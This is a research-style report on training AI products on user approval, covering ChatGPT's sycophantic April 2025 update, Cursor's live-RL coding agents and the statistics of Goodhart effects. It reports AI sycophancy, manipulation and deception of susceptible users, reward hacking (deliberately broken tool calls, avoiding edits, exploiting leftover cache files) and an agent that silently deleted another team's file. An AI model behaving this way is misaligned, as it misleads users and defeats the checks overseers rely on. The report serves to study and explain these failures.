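In the closest experiment, described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used the same Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. They changed its internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks of short weekday chats. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale and felt sadder when conversations with them ended. After four weeks, the researchers detected no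 effect of these versions on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations) or on loneliness and social connection.

The extra appeal also faded, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. A seven-day test would measure it near its peak, so Meta's short tests may overstate how much people will like a warmer model later on. But Kirk and colleagues set the chat schedule, so their study measured how engaging people found the model, not how much they chose to use it.

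Engagement can rise because a chatbot annoys people. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps, which didn't include Meta's. In 37% of them, the app tried to keep the user there with an emotional tactic, such as guilt or a hint of something left unsaid. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity caused the increase, rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made people more inclined to leave the app for good. A metric like depth would count the extra messages as an improvement.

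Longer-term evidence is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the chat service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed more engaged had slightly lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people. The analysis controlled for initial well-being, but it can't rule out that people whose social lives got worse turned to the chatbot.

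Other studies have found benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users who become attached to them, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, and another in which some users said a chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a companion relieved loneliness as well as a human stranger did in one study, but daily texting with a human peer worked better in another. These results suggest that chat characters can help some people, but they don't show that a version with 19% more depth helps them more.

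Meta could test this fairly easily, because it already assigns people at random in its A/B tests. It could keep the two groups on different versions for a few months, then survey a sample of each about loneliness and well-being. By the usual rule of thumb, about 6,400 responses per version would be enough to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, if people in both groups were equally willing to reply.

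## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and training on user approval

OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a model with a fault similar to that of Meta's heart-trained assistant, which Meta had tested only as an experiment. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people absurdly. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that when one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the model answered that the plan had potential.

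Excessive flattery or agreement of this kind is called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts, the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its updates with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update combined changes to memory, the use of feedback and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse.

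An example with invented numbers shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. The primary reward scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. Two new signals are added to this reward, each with a weight of 0.3, and each scores the candid reply 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Rewards in use | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
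|---|---|---|
| primary only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| primary plus one new signal | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| primary plus both new signals | 0.98 | 1.04 |

An engineer who tested either signal alone would find that the model still preferred candour.

OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and neither of its posts reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more bluntly that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries are firmer still, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined the update and concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

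The new reward can't fully explain the sycophancy, because the March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. But the March version had probably also learned from users' approval. A Wall Street Journal article republished in February 2026 by the Greek news site To Vima reports that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between two answers.

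### The checks before launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good, and so did the live A/B test. Engineers had narrowed many candidates to a handful, and a version known internally as HH did best in the live test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The safety evaluations mostly covered malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

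The warning came from staff who chat with each candidate model and judge how it feels to use, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, though some testers were more concerned about tone and style and some felt the model was slightly off.

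OpenAI launched the update because users in the test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison, in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), thinks the biggest mistake was to trust evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That is easier to say in hindsight. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports how often testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out fine, so it's hard to know how much weight OpenAI should have given their unease at the time.

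The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could tell something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each chat. On Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the A/B test could not catch the fault

The A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up votes. If the model had learned to earn them through flattery, it would do the same in the test, and the results would count the flattery as an improvement.

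Suppose 100 candidate updates have all raised approval in training, 60 by becoming more useful and 40 by becoming more flattering. An A/B test on approval passes 95% of each group, so 40% of the updates that pass are still flattering, and the test hasn't helped the company tell the two kinds apart. Now suppose human testers review the same 100 updates and object to half of the flattering ones and, by mistake, a tenth of the useful ones. They pass 20 flattering updates and 54 useful ones, so the flattering share falls to 27%. The testers are unreliable, but their judgments are informative because their mistakes have a different source from the users' votes.

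Adding users to the A/B test wouldn't have helped, because the preference for flattery isn't random error.

A live A/B test can still catch other faults, as it did with version 12 of Meta's chat characters. It can reveal errors in a prediction of users' approval because it measures how they actually respond, but it can miss faults that users approve of.

The other two metrics in OpenAI's test differed little from votes. People who enjoy praise tend to prefer replies that praise them and to come back for more, so good results on all three metrics provided little more evidence than a good result on one.

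Averages also hide harm to small groups. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. An A/B test with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. Even if HH had been terrible for all 70, the average would barely have moved, and some of them might have given it a thumbs-up.

Users can provide an independent check, as they did when their complaints exposed HH within two days. A user has little reason to object to a single compliment, but will notice the pattern after reading a dozen screenshots of the same chatbot praising silly ideas. A survey a month later, or a test that counts how often the model endorses a bad plan, could also provide independent evidence. Either would lose some of its independence if OpenAI started training models to do well on it.

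### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had deliberately trained models on flawed approval to see what they would learn. They started with a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and had other language models play the users. The procedure was:

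1. The model has short conversations with simulated users, in which it replies once or twice.
2. The simulated users rate the replies, and the especially good and bad ratings become thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.
3. The model trains on these labels with a method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation). KTO needs only single replies marked good or bad, whereas DPO needs pairs, so it suits the votes that companies get for free.
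4. The new model talks to more users, and the cycle repeats until satisfaction stops rising.

The researchers chose four situations in which users might approve of something bad:

| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Hearing no mention of the error | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
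| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The starting model showed almost none of them, except in some of the conversations about risky choices. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

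Most people in therapy-style chats probably wouldn't reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of users did so and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to identify the 2% from background information about each user, and it encouraged their harmful wishes while treating everyone else properly. In the main experiment, the background information included hints that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without those hints.

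Most real chatbots don't receive a personality profile of each user, but some have a memory of earlier conversations, which could provide similar clues. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by mixing in ordinary safety training data, which did little even when it made up 75% of the data. They also tested four variants of a filter in which GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations before each round of training. Filtering often helped, but no variant worked best in every setting. In therapy-style chats and political questions, the filter removed much of the problematic material, but the model became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but it learned to discourage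 users from taking the trip instead, in one reply by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety training improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour largely in place. So OpenAI's sensible plan to add a sycophancy test won't be enough if the test presents the model with a generic user.

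The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers instructed them to reward bad behaviour. They admit that this feedback isn't representative and that the set-up for risky choices is unrealistic. The results are good evidence about what training does when some users reward harm, but they don't show how many such users a real product has.

### What sycophancy does to real people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy was. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong every time, but the models said the poster wasn't at fault in 51% of cases.

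They then ran two experiments. In the first, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. In half of the conditions, the model was adjusted to be about as sycophantic as commercial models, and in the other half it was not. In the second experiment, 804 people read a single AI reply to an invented conflict. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

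| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Own conflict | Invented conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.04 (25%) | +2.04 (62%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 (10%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. This comes close to demonstrating OpenAI's problem directly, because the conversations that made people less willing to apologise also received better ratings. A company that ran an A/B test between these two models would have chosen the sycophantic one.

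The effects were much smaller for people's own conflicts than for invented ones. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions straight after the chat and did not check whether anyone apologised. Both groups talked to an AI, so part of the difference may come from the other model persuading people that they were wrong. Those people may not have been wrong, since neither model was given the other person's account.

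Sycophancy also varies by subject. In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, and found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to:

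- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early
- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

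The clearest progress is in measured sycophancy. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported in October 2026 that, by OpenAI's own figures, sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, released in August 2025. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The work of Williams and colleagues is a reason not to rely on the targeted tests alone.

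OpenAI remained interested in user approval and growth. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) write in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from it. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told them that the signals had given daily use a "'wow' bump".

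OpenAI never said it would stop using feedback, so this doesn't necessarily break a promise. The company also now has a sycophancy test, which it lacked in April, but it still faces the pressure that led it to launch HH.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived, restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry, and retired it on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models had taken on the qualities people liked. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was the company's difficulty containing the model's potential for harm. By then a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, breakdowns and at least one killing that involved ChatGPT users. The withdrawn update, HH, was live for only about four days, so it can't account for most of whatever part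 GPT-4o played in these cases.

### The case for listening to approval

Users' approval is evidence that a chatbot is useful. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and no team of testers can try everything that hundreds of millions of people do with a chatbot. People who get wrong answers or broken code tend to say so. The company also argues that users who return must find ChatGPT useful, which is surely true of many of them.

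Ignoring user approval has drawbacks too. GPT-5 was less sycophantic, but many users found it cold and some felt they had lost a friend. Altman admitted that OpenAI had botched the launch, according to Roytburg (2025). Some subscribers told OpenAI that they needed time to move creative work to another model. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him repair his relationship with his parents. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, many of them to keep GPT-4o.

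Neither such accounts nor the lawsuits can show how GPT-4o affected people on average, but the accounts make it hard to argue that warmth is only a way to get users to rate responses highly. A company that trained only on its experts' opinions could end up with a model that suits the experts but not its users, and it couldn't tell without asking users.

Votes are probably safest for finding problems. If thousands of people dislike a reply, someone should read it and work out why. Using the same votes as a reward is riskier, because training then reinforces whatever earns them, as it did with the goodbyes that earned Meta's assistant heart reactions.

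## Cursor's coding agent retrained on live user behaviour

Programmers seldom rate the code an AI assistant writes, but they keep it or delete it. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, trains its models on these reactions and can release a retrained version every few hours, whereas Meta's chat characters got a new version about once a month. (*SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed it Grok Build.) Kept code is probably a better sign of quality than a thumbs-up, because people who keep bad code have to work with it afterwards, but they may take months to find out that it's bad.

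### Cursor Tab

Cursor first used live training for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. The code often gives no indication of what the programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can teach this. In their example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

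0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also takes account of the suggestion's size.

Cursor trained Tab on its reward with policy gradients. The new model, released in September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. With an old acceptance rate of 30%, for example, rejections would have fallen by about 30%. This is an improvement for anyone who finds the suggestions distracting, but it doesn't show that users write better code.

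Acceptance rate can mislead if it is the only target. GitHub originally optimised its assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and keep.

### The five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. A user describes a change in ordinary language, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a further stage that uses real sessions, because it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. One round works like this:

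1. People use the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. Cursor's software converts their reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The team runs the new version on several test sets to check that it hasn't become worse. One of them, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two popular public benchmarks, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).
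5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the next round begins.

The whole round takes about five hours. Speed matters because a policy gradient is an average over the current model's own behaviour, so the data should be on-policy, meaning that it comes from the current model.

Suppose 40% of an older version's edits changed more code than users wanted, and training has since cut this to 5%. If the next round uses last week's sessions, which came from the older version, 40% of the examples still contain the fault, and training corrects for it as strongly as before. The model may then start making edits that are too small. Jackson and colleagues give this overcorrection as one reason to avoid old data. Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that each round needs a large batch.

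They tested the method by retraining Composer 1.5 and running an A/B test on Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user:

| Metric | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues give no starting values, sample size or margin of error. If the changes are relative and users kept 80% of edits before, they now keep 81.8%.

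The first metric is presumably a share of the edits the agent makes, so it would also rise if the agent avoided difficult edits. Keeta's error rate fell for a similar reason when its assistant handed customers straight to a human. Composer did learn to avoid edits at one point, but Jackson and colleagues don't report whether the number of edits changed in the test.

### Broken tool calls

Composer acts through tool calls, which are requests for a program to do something, such as open a file. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward.

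An example with invented numbers shows why this raised the reward. Suppose a solved task earns 1 and a failed one earns −1, so a task with a chance of success q has an expected reward of 2q − 1. A broken call earns 0, which is more than the expected reward for trying when q is below 0.5. Suppose also that 70% of tasks are easy (q = 0.9), 30% are hard (q = 0.2), and a broken call leaves the task unsolved.

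| | Try every task | Break a call on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward on an easy task | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected reward on a hard task | −0.6 | 0 |
| Average over all tasks | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Success rate in the training data | 69% | 90% |
| Tasks actually solved | 69% | 63% |

Training encouraged broken calls even though the training data contained none. Valid attempts at hard tasks mostly received penalties, so training made them less likely. Because the probabilities of everything the model might do must add up to one, broken calls became more likely.

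Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call would then earn −1, so even a hard task would be worth trying.

### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that Composer could always gain by asking more questions. Without a correction, its editing rate would have dropped steeply.

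Jackson and colleagues don't describe the quirk. A simple reward with the same effect would be the share of edits that users keep. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five requests come in and the user's chances of keeping the edit are 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%.

| Requests answered with a question | Expected reward (share of edits kept) | Expected number of kept edits |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 3.0 |
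| the riskiest one | 68% | 2.7 |
| the two riskiest | 77% | 2.3 |
| the three riskiest | 85% | 1.7 |
| the four riskiest | 90% | 0.9 |

Every extra question raises the reward, because dropping the riskiest remaining edit always raises the average. With a fixed penalty, such as a score of 1 for a kept edit, −1 for a deleted one and 0 for a question, asking would raise the expected reward only when the edit had a less than 50% chance of being kept.

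The example reward for Tab has a fixed threshold of this kind, at 25%. Showing nothing is usually harmless in Tab because users haven't asked for a suggestion, but Composer's users have asked for a change. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and changed the reward to stabilise that rate.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training carries a higher risk of reward hacking, since the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that hacking is less likely to go unnoticed than in a simulation, where cheating produces a higher score and nothing contradicts it. Real users want their work done, so an attempted hack in effect shows the company a bug to fix.

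This has some merit, because some hacks work only in simulations. To create practice tasks for a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working program, then asked the model to rebuild it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two ways the model got around this. In one case, it found a leftover cache file and deciphered its format to recover a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. The first workaround wouldn't help a customer who wants a feature that nobody has written yet.

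Models can also behave differently in simulations. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell its environment is fake and will then try tricks to get a better reward. Training on real sessions avoids this problem.

Still, both of Composer's live hacks earned a higher reward in training even though real people were using the product. Cursor caught the avoidance of edits by tracking the editing rate, not because the reward fell. It found the hacks in the simulated tasks similarly, by monitoring the agent with automated tools. Jackson and colleagues are right that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but in each of the hacks it didn't.

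The argument also depends on how quickly users notice a fault. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In that time, a programmer will probably notice code that doesn't run, or a question where they expected an edit. They are much less likely to notice a security hole, or that Composer has copied a function that already exists elsewhere in the program. The copy might cause no trouble until six months later, when somebody fixes a bug in only one of the two. By then, Cursor could have counted the original edit as a success and trained hundreds of new versions.

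Public complaints are mostly about faults that are easy to see. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness appears in 43.4% of the reports and destructive actions in 17.2%, but tampering with tests appears in only 1.2% and hidden backdoors in 0.4%. It is impossible to tell from user reports alone whether hidden faults are rare or users rarely find them.

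As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. It will also be harder to connect the feedback to a particular mistake. Cursor points out that one bad tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, it inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to behave the same way without the hint. This helps with mistakes that somebody can identify during training, but not with those discovered months later.

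### Current cheating rates

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

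| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI, with Cursor | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

Cursor helped to train Grok 4.7, so its score is a bad sign for the company's current work. But it isn't evidence against live training in particular, because Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* mentions a long run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours and doesn't say whether live feedback played a part. The low rates at the top of the table show that a capable agent doesn't have to cheat often.

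One of Gray Swan's examples is a difficult case for the argument about real users. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and reported nothing. The person who gave the instruction would have seen the space they wanted and had no reason to complain.

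The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. So an agent's rate in Gray Swan's scenarios is a poor estimate of its rate in a particular company.

### A metric closer to good code

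Cognition, which makes the rival coding agent Devin, has tried to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. For its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

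Some of the criteria test thoroughness. For example, when a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part they haven't mentioned, a thorough agent fixes both. A user who knew only about the first would probably keep a partial fix, so it would count as a success when measured by the share of edits kept.

When Cognition released the benchmark in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and Grok 4.7 scored 28.6%. In July, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) had reported that Composer 2.5 scored 25.6% on an earlier version of FrontierCode and 76.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a more conventional test. The two tests use different tasks, and Cognition competes with Cursor, but the gap fits Cognition's view that models follow detailed instructions well and often miss unwritten constraints.

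A maintainer's approval is still a proxy for good code. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change in the original project, and Cognition's checks often found subtle problems in the original, including a security vulnerability in one case. The method is also far too slow for live training, since Cursor can't spend 40 hours of an expert's time on each edit and still release a new model every five hours.

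## How noise in a metric limits or cancels the gain from optimising it

Selecting hard on a metric can fail even when nobody cheats and the metric is right on average. Manheim and Garrabrant divide such failures into four types:

- Regressional: picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors.
- Extremal: very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old link between metric and goal no longer holds.
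- Causal: an intervention to raise the metric breaks its link with the goal.
- Adversarial: people with goals of their own respond to the metric and distort it.

Regressional and extremal failures need nothing except selection, so simple probability models can describe them.

### When more selection still helps

Suppose the metric is the goal plus a random error:

M = G + E

G and E are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. G has variance 1 and E has variance s². For normal quantities, the expected goal at a given score is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. The covariance is 1, because E has nothing to do with G, and the variance of M is 1 + s². So

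expected G, given M = m, is m / (1 + s²)

With s = 1, half of any high score is noise on average. Suppose a company picks the version of its assistant with the highest M out of 1,000. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, and M has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's score averages 4.58 and its goal value averages 2.29. If the company could select on G directly, the winner's goal value would average 3.24.

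The company loses about 30% of the possible gain to noise, and the winner's score is twice its real value. But selecting from more candidates still helps, as the winner's expected goal value rises from 1.1 with 10 candidates to 3.4 with a million.

The metric becomes less informative among the top candidates. Its correlation with the goal is 0.71 across all candidates, but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. Strathern's version of Goodhart's law therefore holds here, yet the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

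They also drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. If both are still normal, and c is their covariance, the slope becomes

(Var G + c) / (Var G + Var E + 2c)

This is always positive if the goal varies more than the error. It can be negative if the error varies more and has a strong negative correlation with the goal, but then the metric was negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and nobody should have chosen it. With normal distributions the relationship is linear, so a metric that rises with the goal at ordinary scores also does so at extreme ones.

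### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When errors follow such a distribution, most may be small, but huge ones are much more common than with a normal distribution.

The table compares two kinds of error, both with variance 1, for the same normally distributed goal. The heavy-tailed error has a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², which falls roughly as 1/x⁴ for large x.

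| Score on the metric | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |

Both metrics have a correlation of 0.71 with the goal, and up to a score of 3 the heavy-tailed one predicts the goal better. Above 3, higher scores on that metric predict worse results on the goal. Using it to pick the best of 1,000 candidates yields about 0.65, compared with 1.1 for the best of 10.

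A score of 10 requires a very good candidate, a very large error, or some of each. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, a fairly high value of each is more probable than an extreme value of one, so the score probably reflects both. If the error is heavy-tailed, a single extreme error is by far the most likely explanation, and the score gives almost no information about the candidate.

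El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove several results about how selecting harder on a metric affects the goal. When the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises and then levels off. When the error follows a power law, the expected goal rises, then falls back to its value without selection. If the goal has the heavier tail, the metric works extremely well among the top-scoring candidates, because a few are so good that no error can match them.

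With a power-law error, the metric and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1, the error's density falls with the fourth power of its size, and the company keeps every candidate that scores above 10. A worthless candidate needs an error above 10 to get in, and a perfect one needs an error above 9. When a power-law error exceeds a high threshold, the average excess is proportional to the threshold, and in this case is half of it. Among the admitted candidates, the worthless ones therefore score 15 on average and the perfect ones 14.5.

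El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from their power-law case. With a correlation of 0.9 between metric and goal, selecting less than about the top half can backfire. With 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely taking the top 1% requires 0.99995. I wouldn't apply these numbers widely. The heavy-tailed example above has a correlation of 0.71, at which the rule allows no selection, yet the best policy there is to take roughly the top 4%. The safe amount of selection depends on the shapes of both distributions, and you can't infer either shape from a correlation in ordinary data.

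### Errors that depend on the outcome

In practice, a metric's errors are rarely independent of what it measures. Extremal failure is the most familiar example. Suppose a delivery assistant's reply of x words has a quality of x − x²/200 points. Quality peaks at 100 words, but the old replies were all between 20 and 60 words long. In that range, the linear metric 6 + 0.6x is never wrong by more than 2 points. For a reply of 200 words, it predicts 126 points when the true quality is 0.

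Averaging more ratings would reduce random noise, but it wouldn't correct this error, because the records contain no 200-word replies. Manheim and Garrabrant call this error model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where the relationship itself differs in the extreme region. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge can handle.

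Even if a metric's error averages zero, optimising the metric can harm the goal when the error's distribution depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same zero average and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a slightly heavier tail for worse outcomes. As the selection threshold rises, bad outcomes make up a growing share of those selected, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit. A company would miss this problem if it checked only the error's average and variance at each level of the goal.

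This example is artificial and needs outcomes that can be bad without limit. But the dependence it relies on is plausible, because a made-up answer, stated confidently, may sometimes impress a customer more than any honest answer could.

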